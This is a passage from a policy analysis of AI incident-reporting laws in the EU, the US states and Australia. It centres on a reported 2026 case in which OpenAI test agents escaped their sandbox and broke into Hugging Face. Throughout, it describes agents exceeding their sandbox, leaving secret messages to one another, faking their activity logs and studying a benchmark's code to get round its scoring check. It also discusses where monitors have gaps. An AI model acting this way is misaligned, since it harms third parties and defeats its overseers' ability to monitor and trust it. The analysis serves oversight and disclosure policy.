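She said that requests for information are usually the first step and that investigations could follow. By late November the Commission had not announced any fines or any finding that a company had broken the Act.

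### What the public learns

Very little of this information reaches the public. The closing paragraph of Article 55 requires the authorities to treat what they obtain as confidential, including trade secrets. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki, but Regnier would not say when. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". He also declined to give AFP details of what the requests for information had produced.

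So the public knows that OpenAI reported the wiki, where nobody has shown measurable harm, and that it failed to report the RubyGems incident.

Confidential information can still be useful to other authorities. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Article 78(5) lets the Commission share it with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The AI Office also runs a tool that lets people who work with a developer report possible violations securely, which could bring in evidence that the developer missed or preferred not to send.

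### Doubts about the AI Office

The AI Office has around 125 staff. Benifei considers this nowhere near enough for the risks and wants the Commission to guarantee the office political backing, independence and technical staff. Pandit agrees that the office needs far more people and expertise. The Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford add some technical knowledge, but the panel's members are advisers, and most work at universities.

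Staff numbers matter because much depends on checking what companies submit. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU lacks the capacity to verify them. Access to models is also a problem. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

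The same official admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. Earlier EU investigations of US technology firms under other laws had already angered Washington, and some had ended in fines worth billions.

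## Reporting duties in the United States and Australia

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the authorities. Only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require a report. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027, define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as SB 53, so they would probably not have required a report either.

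### Who has to report

In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model before its release. The state laws largely avoid this problem because they define a model by the computing power used to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an unreleased prototype built on an earlier model can qualify. California's reporting form must also cover whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model.

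The duty to report applies to frontier developers of any size. However, the California and New York laws impose civil penalties for failing to report only on large developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

AISI and Irregular test models that other organisations have trained, so they would have no duty to report under these laws, just as they have none under the EU's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

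### What counts as an incident

All three laws use the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
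- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

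An escape from a cyber evaluation can easily involve both an unsupervised cyberattack and a loss of control, but it usually doesn't cause injury or damage on this scale. Like the EU's definition of a serious incident, this one leaves out most near misses.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
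| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
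| Who receives the usual report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Access through public records requests | None | None | None |
| First summary of incidents due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

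*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* give the starting dates in those two states. The details for Illinois come partly from the bill as the state Senate passed it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but summaries of the signed law support the main points. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the 72-hour deadline and the recipients, and a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft gives the penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the definitions closely follow those of the other two states. The annual outside audits in Illinois begin only in 2028.

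The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait to finish its own investigation. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves it more room to argue that it was still establishing the facts. All three states let a developer amend its first report.

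OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public on 21 July. If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have been 23 July under a 72-hour rule and 4 August under California's rule, so neither rule would have required OpenAI to act faster once it knew of the attack.

California requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer could meet these requirements in a very short report, without disclosing the containment configuration, the number of runs or how it searched its transcripts.

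Very little of the reported information reaches the public. CalMatters (2025) points out that even California's legislators may receive incident reports with alleged trade secrets removed. The state's annual summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and the first one may cover few incidents.

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A victim like Hugging Face could use it, but the state is required to review only the reports that developers submit.

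### Why the Hugging Face attack did not qualify

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

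The law's wording clearly supports this conclusion for most of the definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack doesn't qualify as a loss of control or as an injury from stolen weights. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage is far below $1 billion. The law counts intangible property, so stolen code might add to the total, but a fall in the value of a company's shares would not.

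Whether the deception category applies is harder to decide. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's report. OpenAI could repeat its claim that no tampering it observed in the tool-use record affected the logs its monitors relied on. But the definition covers deception used "to subvert" a developer's controls or monitoring, and it does not clearly require the deception to succeed.

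KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different explanation, that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is too broad, because the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to bring out that deception. The task in ExploitGym was to hack a target program, not to deceive OpenAI. The exclusion better fits another test KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message.

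So whether the attack qualified probably depends on whether the agents' deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because about 700 agents joined an attack on another company while some falsified their records. But the agents wanted help with their test tasks, and an intrusion of this kind falls far short of 50 deaths. Snow also gave his assessment 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their main findings, when there was much less public evidence of deception.

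If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and even one patient had been hurt as a result, California's law would have treated the attack as a loss of control causing bodily injury. The number of companies the agents broke into or files they copied would not have mattered unless the damage passed $1 billion.

Most of the other known cases fall outside SB 53 for the same reason. The agent in AISI's test hid its earlier activity, but it was trying to deceive the people running an open-source project, and SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. Fischer and Presta's conclusion that no escape has "clearly met that bar" is therefore well founded, although the Hugging Face case is arguable.

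### How the threshold became so high

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

New York made a similar change. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version that would have required developers to report critical harm and events suggesting that a model could cause it. One example of such an event was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The National Law Review lists another, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. This definition would have fitted the attack much better, because the agents at OpenAI did things nobody had asked them to do and the controls failed. The developer would still have had to judge whether the event suggested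 a risk of critical harm.

New York repealed that version in March 2026 and adopted California's definition. Illinois signed its law on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. All three states had chosen a definition based mainly on serious harm before the public knew of a large escape.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener is defending his own proposal while running for Congress, and he gave Mission Local only a general reason, that the bill could be triggered in several ways. OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

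Newsom's office replied to such criticism that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it need not review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the required review does not address the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed. New York's annual report can include recommendations to change any part of that state's law, but the first report is not due until 2028.

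GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover models at those stages in principle. Lowering the harm threshold would therefore make more escapes reportable than widening the range of models covered would.

### Other duties that affect containment claims

The state laws rarely require a developer to report an escape, but some of their other rules affect how the developer contains its tests and what it claims about them.

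California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They also have to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage this risk, including the possibility that a model gets around oversight. The law does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether running a model in a cyber evaluation counts. If it does, the state could learn about weak containment before a model escapes, but only if the developer considers the weakness a catastrophic risk.

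A large developer in California or New York can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. A specific containment promise in the framework would therefore be enforceable, unlike the same promise in a blog post. This may encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague, since it is hard to prove that a vague promise was broken.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, which could include claims about containment. A developer doesn't have to announce that its tests are isolated, but it could face a penalty if it does so knowing that they are not. The laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic could have stated in good faith in June 2026 that it knew of no escapes, but a court might still ask whether it was reasonable to say so without having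 searched the transcripts.

Employees may reveal what a company leaves out, and SB 53 protects some of them. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An engineer who reported an escape that did little harm might not qualify on the first ground, because the danger must meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

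California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. He announced an investigation into the attack even though the Office of Emergency Services had found that it did not have to be reported. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so an attack that falls below the law's reporting threshold can still have legal consequences.

### The federal position

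US federal law does not clearly require developers to report these escapes. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access it had. Fischer and Presta argue that no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts on its own.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing to Hugging Face, he would expect the authorities to treat it differently, as cyber-espionage and a likely crime under the Act, leading eventually to an indictment or sanctions. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack test programs, not another company. Staff may have been careless to let a run continue after an alarm, but that is different from intending a break-in.

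Even if prosecutors could overcome this problem, the law would help them punish an intrusion but would not require a developer to report it. OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED notes that no comparable duty of public disclosure exists for escapes. Most of the known attacks did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so data breach laws would often not apply.

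#### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main arrangement for examining frontier models is voluntary and concerns their release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to aicentral, the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Treasury until 1 August to design a classified process for identifying which models it covers. Developers of those models can then give federal evaluators up to 30 days of access before public release. The order forbids officials from treating this access as a licensing or approval requirement.

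Only the NSA's director can decide that a model is covered, and the criteria are secret, so a developer may not know in advance where the threshold lies. The timing of the review matters more for containment. Developers run many of their cyber evaluations well over 30 days before release, and they may never release some of the models they test, like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, so a review shortly before release could miss those evaluations and models.

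The US government has already used stronger powers over releases. In June, the Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models worldwide under export control law. For 12 days after GPT-5.6 Sol launched, the White House also limited access to partners the government had vetted. These measures controlled who could use the models but did not create a general duty to report an escape.

#### Bills in Congress

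The AI Kill Switch Act would come closer to imposing such a duty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most capable models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability if a system appeared capable of catastrophic harm.

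The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to report qualifying incidents and preserve model weights and telemetry (automatically recorded operating data) for investigators. The duty to preserve evidence would be an important addition to the state rules, because SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but doesn't require them to keep transcripts or network logs.

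The number of escapes developers would have to report depends on which incidents qualify. If Congress used the states' definition, the bill would add little. Its heaviest penalty, up to $20 million a day, is for defying an order from the Secretary.

A separate Senate bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. Negotiators were still drafting it in the second week of September, according to AI Central. That week OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements, including incident reporting. Neither proposal had led to a clear federal duty to report escapes by the end of November.

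A federal duty could also replace much state reporting. California and New York can designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that chooses to follow it then counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California officials could lose direct access to the reports even if the federal rule covered more incidents.

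### Australia and the Medicare breach

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the Australian government about the breach of the country's Medicare statistics portal. It took a month to do so and later apologised for how it had handled the breach.

A month is twice as long as California allows and about ten times as long as New York and Illinois will allow. The states' approach, a short first report that the developer can amend, would suit this kind of case. OpenAI could have told the Australian government which system its agent had entered and when, then sent corrections as its investigation continued.

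However, the American laws would not have ensured this even if the breach had met their definition. They require developers to report to state authorities, but not to notify the organisation their model has entered. California can pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may choose to share them with "other governmental entities", which might include an Australian agency.

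## Arguments over mandatory and public disclosure

A government could require developers to disclose incidents without making the disclosures public, so mandatory disclosure and public disclosure need separate justifications. In the EU and California, developers must already report certain incidents, but the authorities keep most of what they receive confidential. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack was public, although no law clearly required it.

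### The case for a duty

Without a duty to disclose, developers decide what outsiders learn and when, as OpenAI did when it kept quiet about the hijacked German wiki. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask for a list of every escape, citing an employee's remark, reported by Time, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A week later OpenAI published six cases but said it knew of others.

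Companies also control when they disclose. In TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an executive at the IT company Advania UK argues that the summer's disclosures followed the developers' timetable, because once one escape was public, the other developers hurried to disclose theirs so they wouldn't seem to be hiding something. This account fits Anthropic fairly well but not Meta or Google, which confirmed their cases only after journalists had found them.

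Arnold and Llerena argue that developers understand their models far better than governments do, and that real incidents can help settle disagreements about the risks. They add that under a voluntary system, a company that discloses information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't. A duty to disclose would reduce this disadvantage, because withholding information would be illegal.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Officials showed industry the final version in early August, after OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack.

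### How a duty could backfire

A legal duty to disclose can produce very short reports. California requires little more than a date and a plain statement, whereas OpenAI volunteered more than 30 pages. Once a law defines what a company must report, the company's lawyers have a reason to advise against adding anything, since each extra sentence could be wrong or be used as evidence.

A narrow definition of a reportable incident adds to the problem. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to establish that an incident involved deception or increased risk before the law requires a report, even though the report is meant to help establish this. They would require reports of events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. A brief report would be enough for most of these events, and regulators could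 adjust the list of reportable events as they learned more.

This approach would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, but a developer whose agents had probed the same proxy for months could argue that it learned nothing from the latest attempt. A rule based on a simple event, such as contact with a system outside the test's permitted scope, would depend less on the developer's judgement.

Disclosure duties can also burden small developers more, because they have fewer lawyers and compliance staff. Lawmakers usually respond by setting thresholds for who is covered. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three categories of coverage. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Few small companies can afford to train at that scale.

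Exemptions can also miss incidents. A single researcher was using the tool that copied WorkOS's customer data in October, and a threshold based on training would probably not cover that researcher. Searching the transcripts is likely to be the most expensive part of a containment disclosure, and its cost grows with the number of runs. A small developer with 500 runs has much less to search than Anthropic had.

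The worst effect would be to discourage developers from looking for escapes. If developers must report an escape only once they discover it, a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments, where a company that must report its findings but faces no minimum standard for the assessments benefits from doing fewer or weaker ones. For cyber evaluations, the law could require developers to search all transcripts and network logs within a fixed time after each test and to measure how many planted escapes the search finds.

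Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports for most incidents, so that staff can deal with an incident before reporting it. Where speed matters, a short notice could come first and the details later.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September, GovAI published seven recommendations for improving the American and European reporting rules. The table lists each one alongside a fact from 2026 that shows why it might help.

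| Recommendation | Related fact from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that led the attack |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only one week |
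| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | California's SB 53 does not require developers to keep transcripts or network logs |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting | States began investigating OpenAI after it admitted its part in the attack |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror in early July, and agents were back on the internet a day after cyber evaluations resumed |

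Near misses are probably the most useful addition, because developers and regulators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. Reports of such events can reveal new risks, show whether safeguards work, and help insurers estimate what to charge.

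Taken literally, "could have" might flood a regulator with reports, since an agent may test dozens of barriers in a single run. A workable rule would require the developer to file an individual report when a barrier failed or was missing, even if no harm followed, and to include only a count of blocked attempts in its next periodic report.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to count the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May but not report it, whereas it would have had to report the successful attempt on 26 May once it learned of it.

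Covering training, evaluation and internal use would matter more in the EU, where the status of unreleased prototypes is disputed, than in California.

### Legal protection for early reports

OpenAI's admission had legal consequences within two weeks. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve everything related to the attack. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record", part of which came from OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* reports that Alabama later subpoenaed all documents on the attack and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand.

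A safe harbour would shield a company from some legal consequences if it reported early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours a stricter approach, in which companies stay liable for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor". Under its proposal, this liability is the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

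These positions are compatible if the protection is narrow. A regulator could agree not to fine a developer for a near miss reported within days. The developer would still be liable to any company its model had broken into, and it would lose the protection if it deliberately left something out of its report.

GovAI's proposed pilot makes sense because nobody knows how many incidents companies hide for legal reasons. Companies may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and a safe harbour would not help with that.

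### What publication adds

Confidential reports to a capable regulator could achieve much of the purpose of mandatory disclosure. Publication lets more people examine the evidence, many of them outside government. Arnold and Llerena point out that employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics analysed the public facts within days of OpenAI's first statement. They argue that these public discussions would make the investigation much better.

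Publication can also warn victims whom neither the developer nor the regulator has identified, because a company that knows how the agents got in can search its own logs for the same signs. OpenAI's first statement named only Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that a week later, an executive at Modal confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of Modal's customers.

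Other developers benefit too. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's search, which probably led in turn to Irregular's warnings to Google and Meta.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others already had a private channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, under an agreement described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* for getting timely, usable information to the right recipients. Developers could use such a channel to share details too sensitive to publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone ever sent a warning.

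TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that some security researchers blamed the attack on a misconfigured test, which would weaken the case for wider sharing and an industry-wide response. However, configuration mistakes are easy to repeat, and the same one affected several of Irregular's customers.

### Whether publication helps attackers

A description of how a developer contains its tests might help somebody defeat the containment. Security engineers' long-standing answer to this worry comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply the idea to many other systems, assuming that attackers will eventually learn the design because documents leak and staff change jobs. They therefore limit what must stay secret to something small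 that they can replace quickly.

A model cannot escape a sandbox that has no route to the outside, even if it has read a description of the sandbox. If reading the description would be enough for a model to escape, the sandbox was already weak, and a capable model might find the weakness by itself. OpenAI's agents, for example, found the flaws in the package mirror by probing it.

The principle doesn't apply to the secrets a design depends on. Anyone who has a live credential can use it, so a developer should revoke any exposed credentials and not publish any.

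Unpatched flaws are another exception, because a system that has one doesn't work as its designers intended. The mirror at OpenAI ran a commercial product that other companies also use. If OpenAI had published the flaw before the product's maker fixed it, attackers could have used it against those companies.

The principle applies only partly to monitoring. Every monitor misses some behaviour, and anyone who knows what it misses can exploit the gap. Before the escape of 20 September, OpenAI had set one detector to ignore the environment where the escape took place. Publishing that setting in advance would have shown where unusual traffic would raise no alarm. A developer can keep its detection rules confidential and still disclose how much of the time its monitors ran and how many staged escapes they caught.

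### Whether models could learn from published text

The model under test might itself benefit from a containment disclosure. Agents already appear to use published material about their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents that had reached the internet read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and learned that the test also checks how an agent obtained its flag.

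Most of the agents already had the correct flag, because the code made it easy to work out. They believed the scoring system would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way round the second check. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, so the attacks couldn't improve their scores.

Publishing the paper and code helped the agents cheat and gave them a reason to continue the attack. But both described how the test worked, not how OpenAI contained the agents, and the agents could read them online only because containment had already failed.

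A disclosure might also end up in a future model's training data. Developers can filter such documents out, but this won't stop a model with internet access from finding them during a test. It is safer to assume that the model has access to the published design.

A developer could reduce the risk by publishing configuration details only after changing the configuration. Readers would lose little, since an escape rate describes past runs. Anything that works only while the model doesn't know about it, such as a decoy credential, should stay secret for as long as the developer uses it.

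### Trade secrets and unfair comparisons

The trade-secret objection is weak for most of a containment disclosure. A rival gains little commercially from learning how many runs escaped or who checked the firewall. The same is probably true of the prompt in the Hugging Face case. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use as they are or adapt. OpenAI didn't publish the version it used or respond to her request for comment about it.

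The objection is stronger for complete transcripts, because rivals could train their own models on the reasoning in them. OpenAI nevertheless gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning. This shows that a developer can let outsiders examine transcripts without publishing them.

Publication can also mislead people who compare companies. If readers treat a higher escape rate, such as AISI's, as proof of worse containment, developers have a reason to define escapes narrowly and look for them less.

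Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. This would protect candid companies, but it would also stop the public from holding careless ones to account. It would be better for companies to use common definitions and publish their figures with the number of runs and the quality of their search for problems. Keeping the figures secret wouldn't prevent comparisons, because readers could still compare companies using press reports and lawsuits, which are less complete.

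### The demand for OpenAI's logs

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" on 25 July (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). His two main requests were for the traces of the agents involved and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*).

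A trace records what engineers asked an agent to do and the steps it took. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue said traces would help people tell whether a human, the system or the AI had made a mistake. He also called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks carried out by agents.

Others wanted transcripts for similar reasons. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, asking whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing its review.

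On 10 August Casar and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly and answer 23 questions. They wanted to know how many previously unknown flaws the models had found, whether anyone had patched them, and whether other users of the software were still exposed. OpenAI would have to answer those questions before it could safely publish full logs, which might show how to exploit any unpatched flaw. The members were willing to accept a detailed description of the agents' reasoning instead of the traces.

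On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) instead requested a briefing. OpenAI could share more sensitive details in a closed briefing than in public, but outside researchers would have nothing to examine.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, with a blog post that quoted short extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. Some extracts show agents celebrating a successful break-in, and others show agents refusing to take part because they consider the hacking unethical. OpenAI did not release the logs, and on 31 August it referred Casar to its own publications and those of METR, Redwood Research and others.

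Rep. Greg Casar replied on 2 September that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". Anthropic had received a similar request and had not released its logs either. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Anthropic also failed to answer a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised container in the past year.

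Casar was right that the extracts were no substitute for the logs. OpenAI selected them, so they show that some agents refused but not how many. Publishing the full logs would have disclosed too much, because the agents had collected credentials and private data from Hugging Face and had found flaws in several companies' software.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish a random sample of transcripts, drawn by someone outside OpenAI, with credentials, personal data and details of unpatched flaws removed. Random selection would let readers estimate how common a behaviour was. If the sample were a few dozen transcripts, people could check every redaction by hand.

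Hugging Face's account of the attack suggests that companies can safely publish technical detail after making repairs. Forlini found that the account included specific lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's technical report contained no code. Hugging Face published more detail even though it had more to lose from a repeat of the attack.

### Lessons from software flaws and aviation

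Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish dangerous information. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days and publishes the details if the maker misses that deadline. In 2025 it also began publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving the technical details.

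Disclosure of an escape could follow the same pattern. The developer would promptly announce that an escape had happened and whom it affected, then publish the method once the relevant companies had fixed the flaws. OpenAI's disclosures roughly followed this order, with a short statement in July and the technical report five weeks later.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on a finder who is independent of the maker and can publish if the maker delays. When an AI developer discovers that a model has escaped from the developer's own test, the developer is responsible for both the fault and its publication, so a regulator or verifier would have to set and enforce the deadline.

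Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces aviation rules. NASA removes identifying details and publishes reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

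This resembles a narrow safe harbour, and candid reporting is less risky because the body that receives the reports is separate from the one that enforces the rules. But anonymity is much harder in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Aviation's confidential system may therefore suit individual employees better than companies. For example, an engineer could report a near miss that managers had decided not to disclose.

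AI incident reporting may need both mandatory and voluntary channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to support this combination. For containment, developers could be required to report escapes and failed barriers, while employees and outside researchers could report other concerns through a confidential channel.

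### Who could receive which information

Some existing proposals would give different information to different recipients. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* would put some risk indicators in a public summary but send those about insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. Arnold and Llerena want governments to pass on information about software flaws to affected companies and to support public discussion where possible.

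The table extends this approach to containment. The division in the first three rows partly follows those proposals, and the reasons come from the objections to publication. An affected organisation should immediately receive everything about its own systems, whatever the developer tells others.

| Recipient | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Who built and ran the test, the types of outside connection, missing safeguards, instructions, number and length of runs, definition of an escape, attempts, escapes, a summary of near misses, harm, and how well the search worked | Readers need this to interpret a containment claim, and it gives an attacker little help |
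| Other developers | How agents got past a barrier, faults in a shared contractor's environment, and signs to look for in old transcripts | They may have the same fault and can fix it before the details become public |
| A regulator | Individual reports of near misses, unpatched flaws, insider threats, and the names of affected organisations that want to avoid publicity | It can warn people at risk and set a deadline for repairs and publication |
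| A verifier alone | Full transcripts and network logs, the exact configuration, detection rules, decoys, and the list of planted escapes | Checking a claim requires this evidence, but it may contain private data or help a model evade monitoring |

Information can become available to more people over time. A flaw known only to the regulator and the software's maker can become public after users have had time to install the fix, and detection rules can become public once the developer has replaced them.

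A developer could hide an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive, so someone else should be able to challenge what it withholds from the public. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the post Redwood Research published, although the two agreed on wording to describe the redactions. A verifier with the right to publish its own conclusions could at least tell the public that the evidence contradicts a developer's claim, even if the evidence has to stay confidential.

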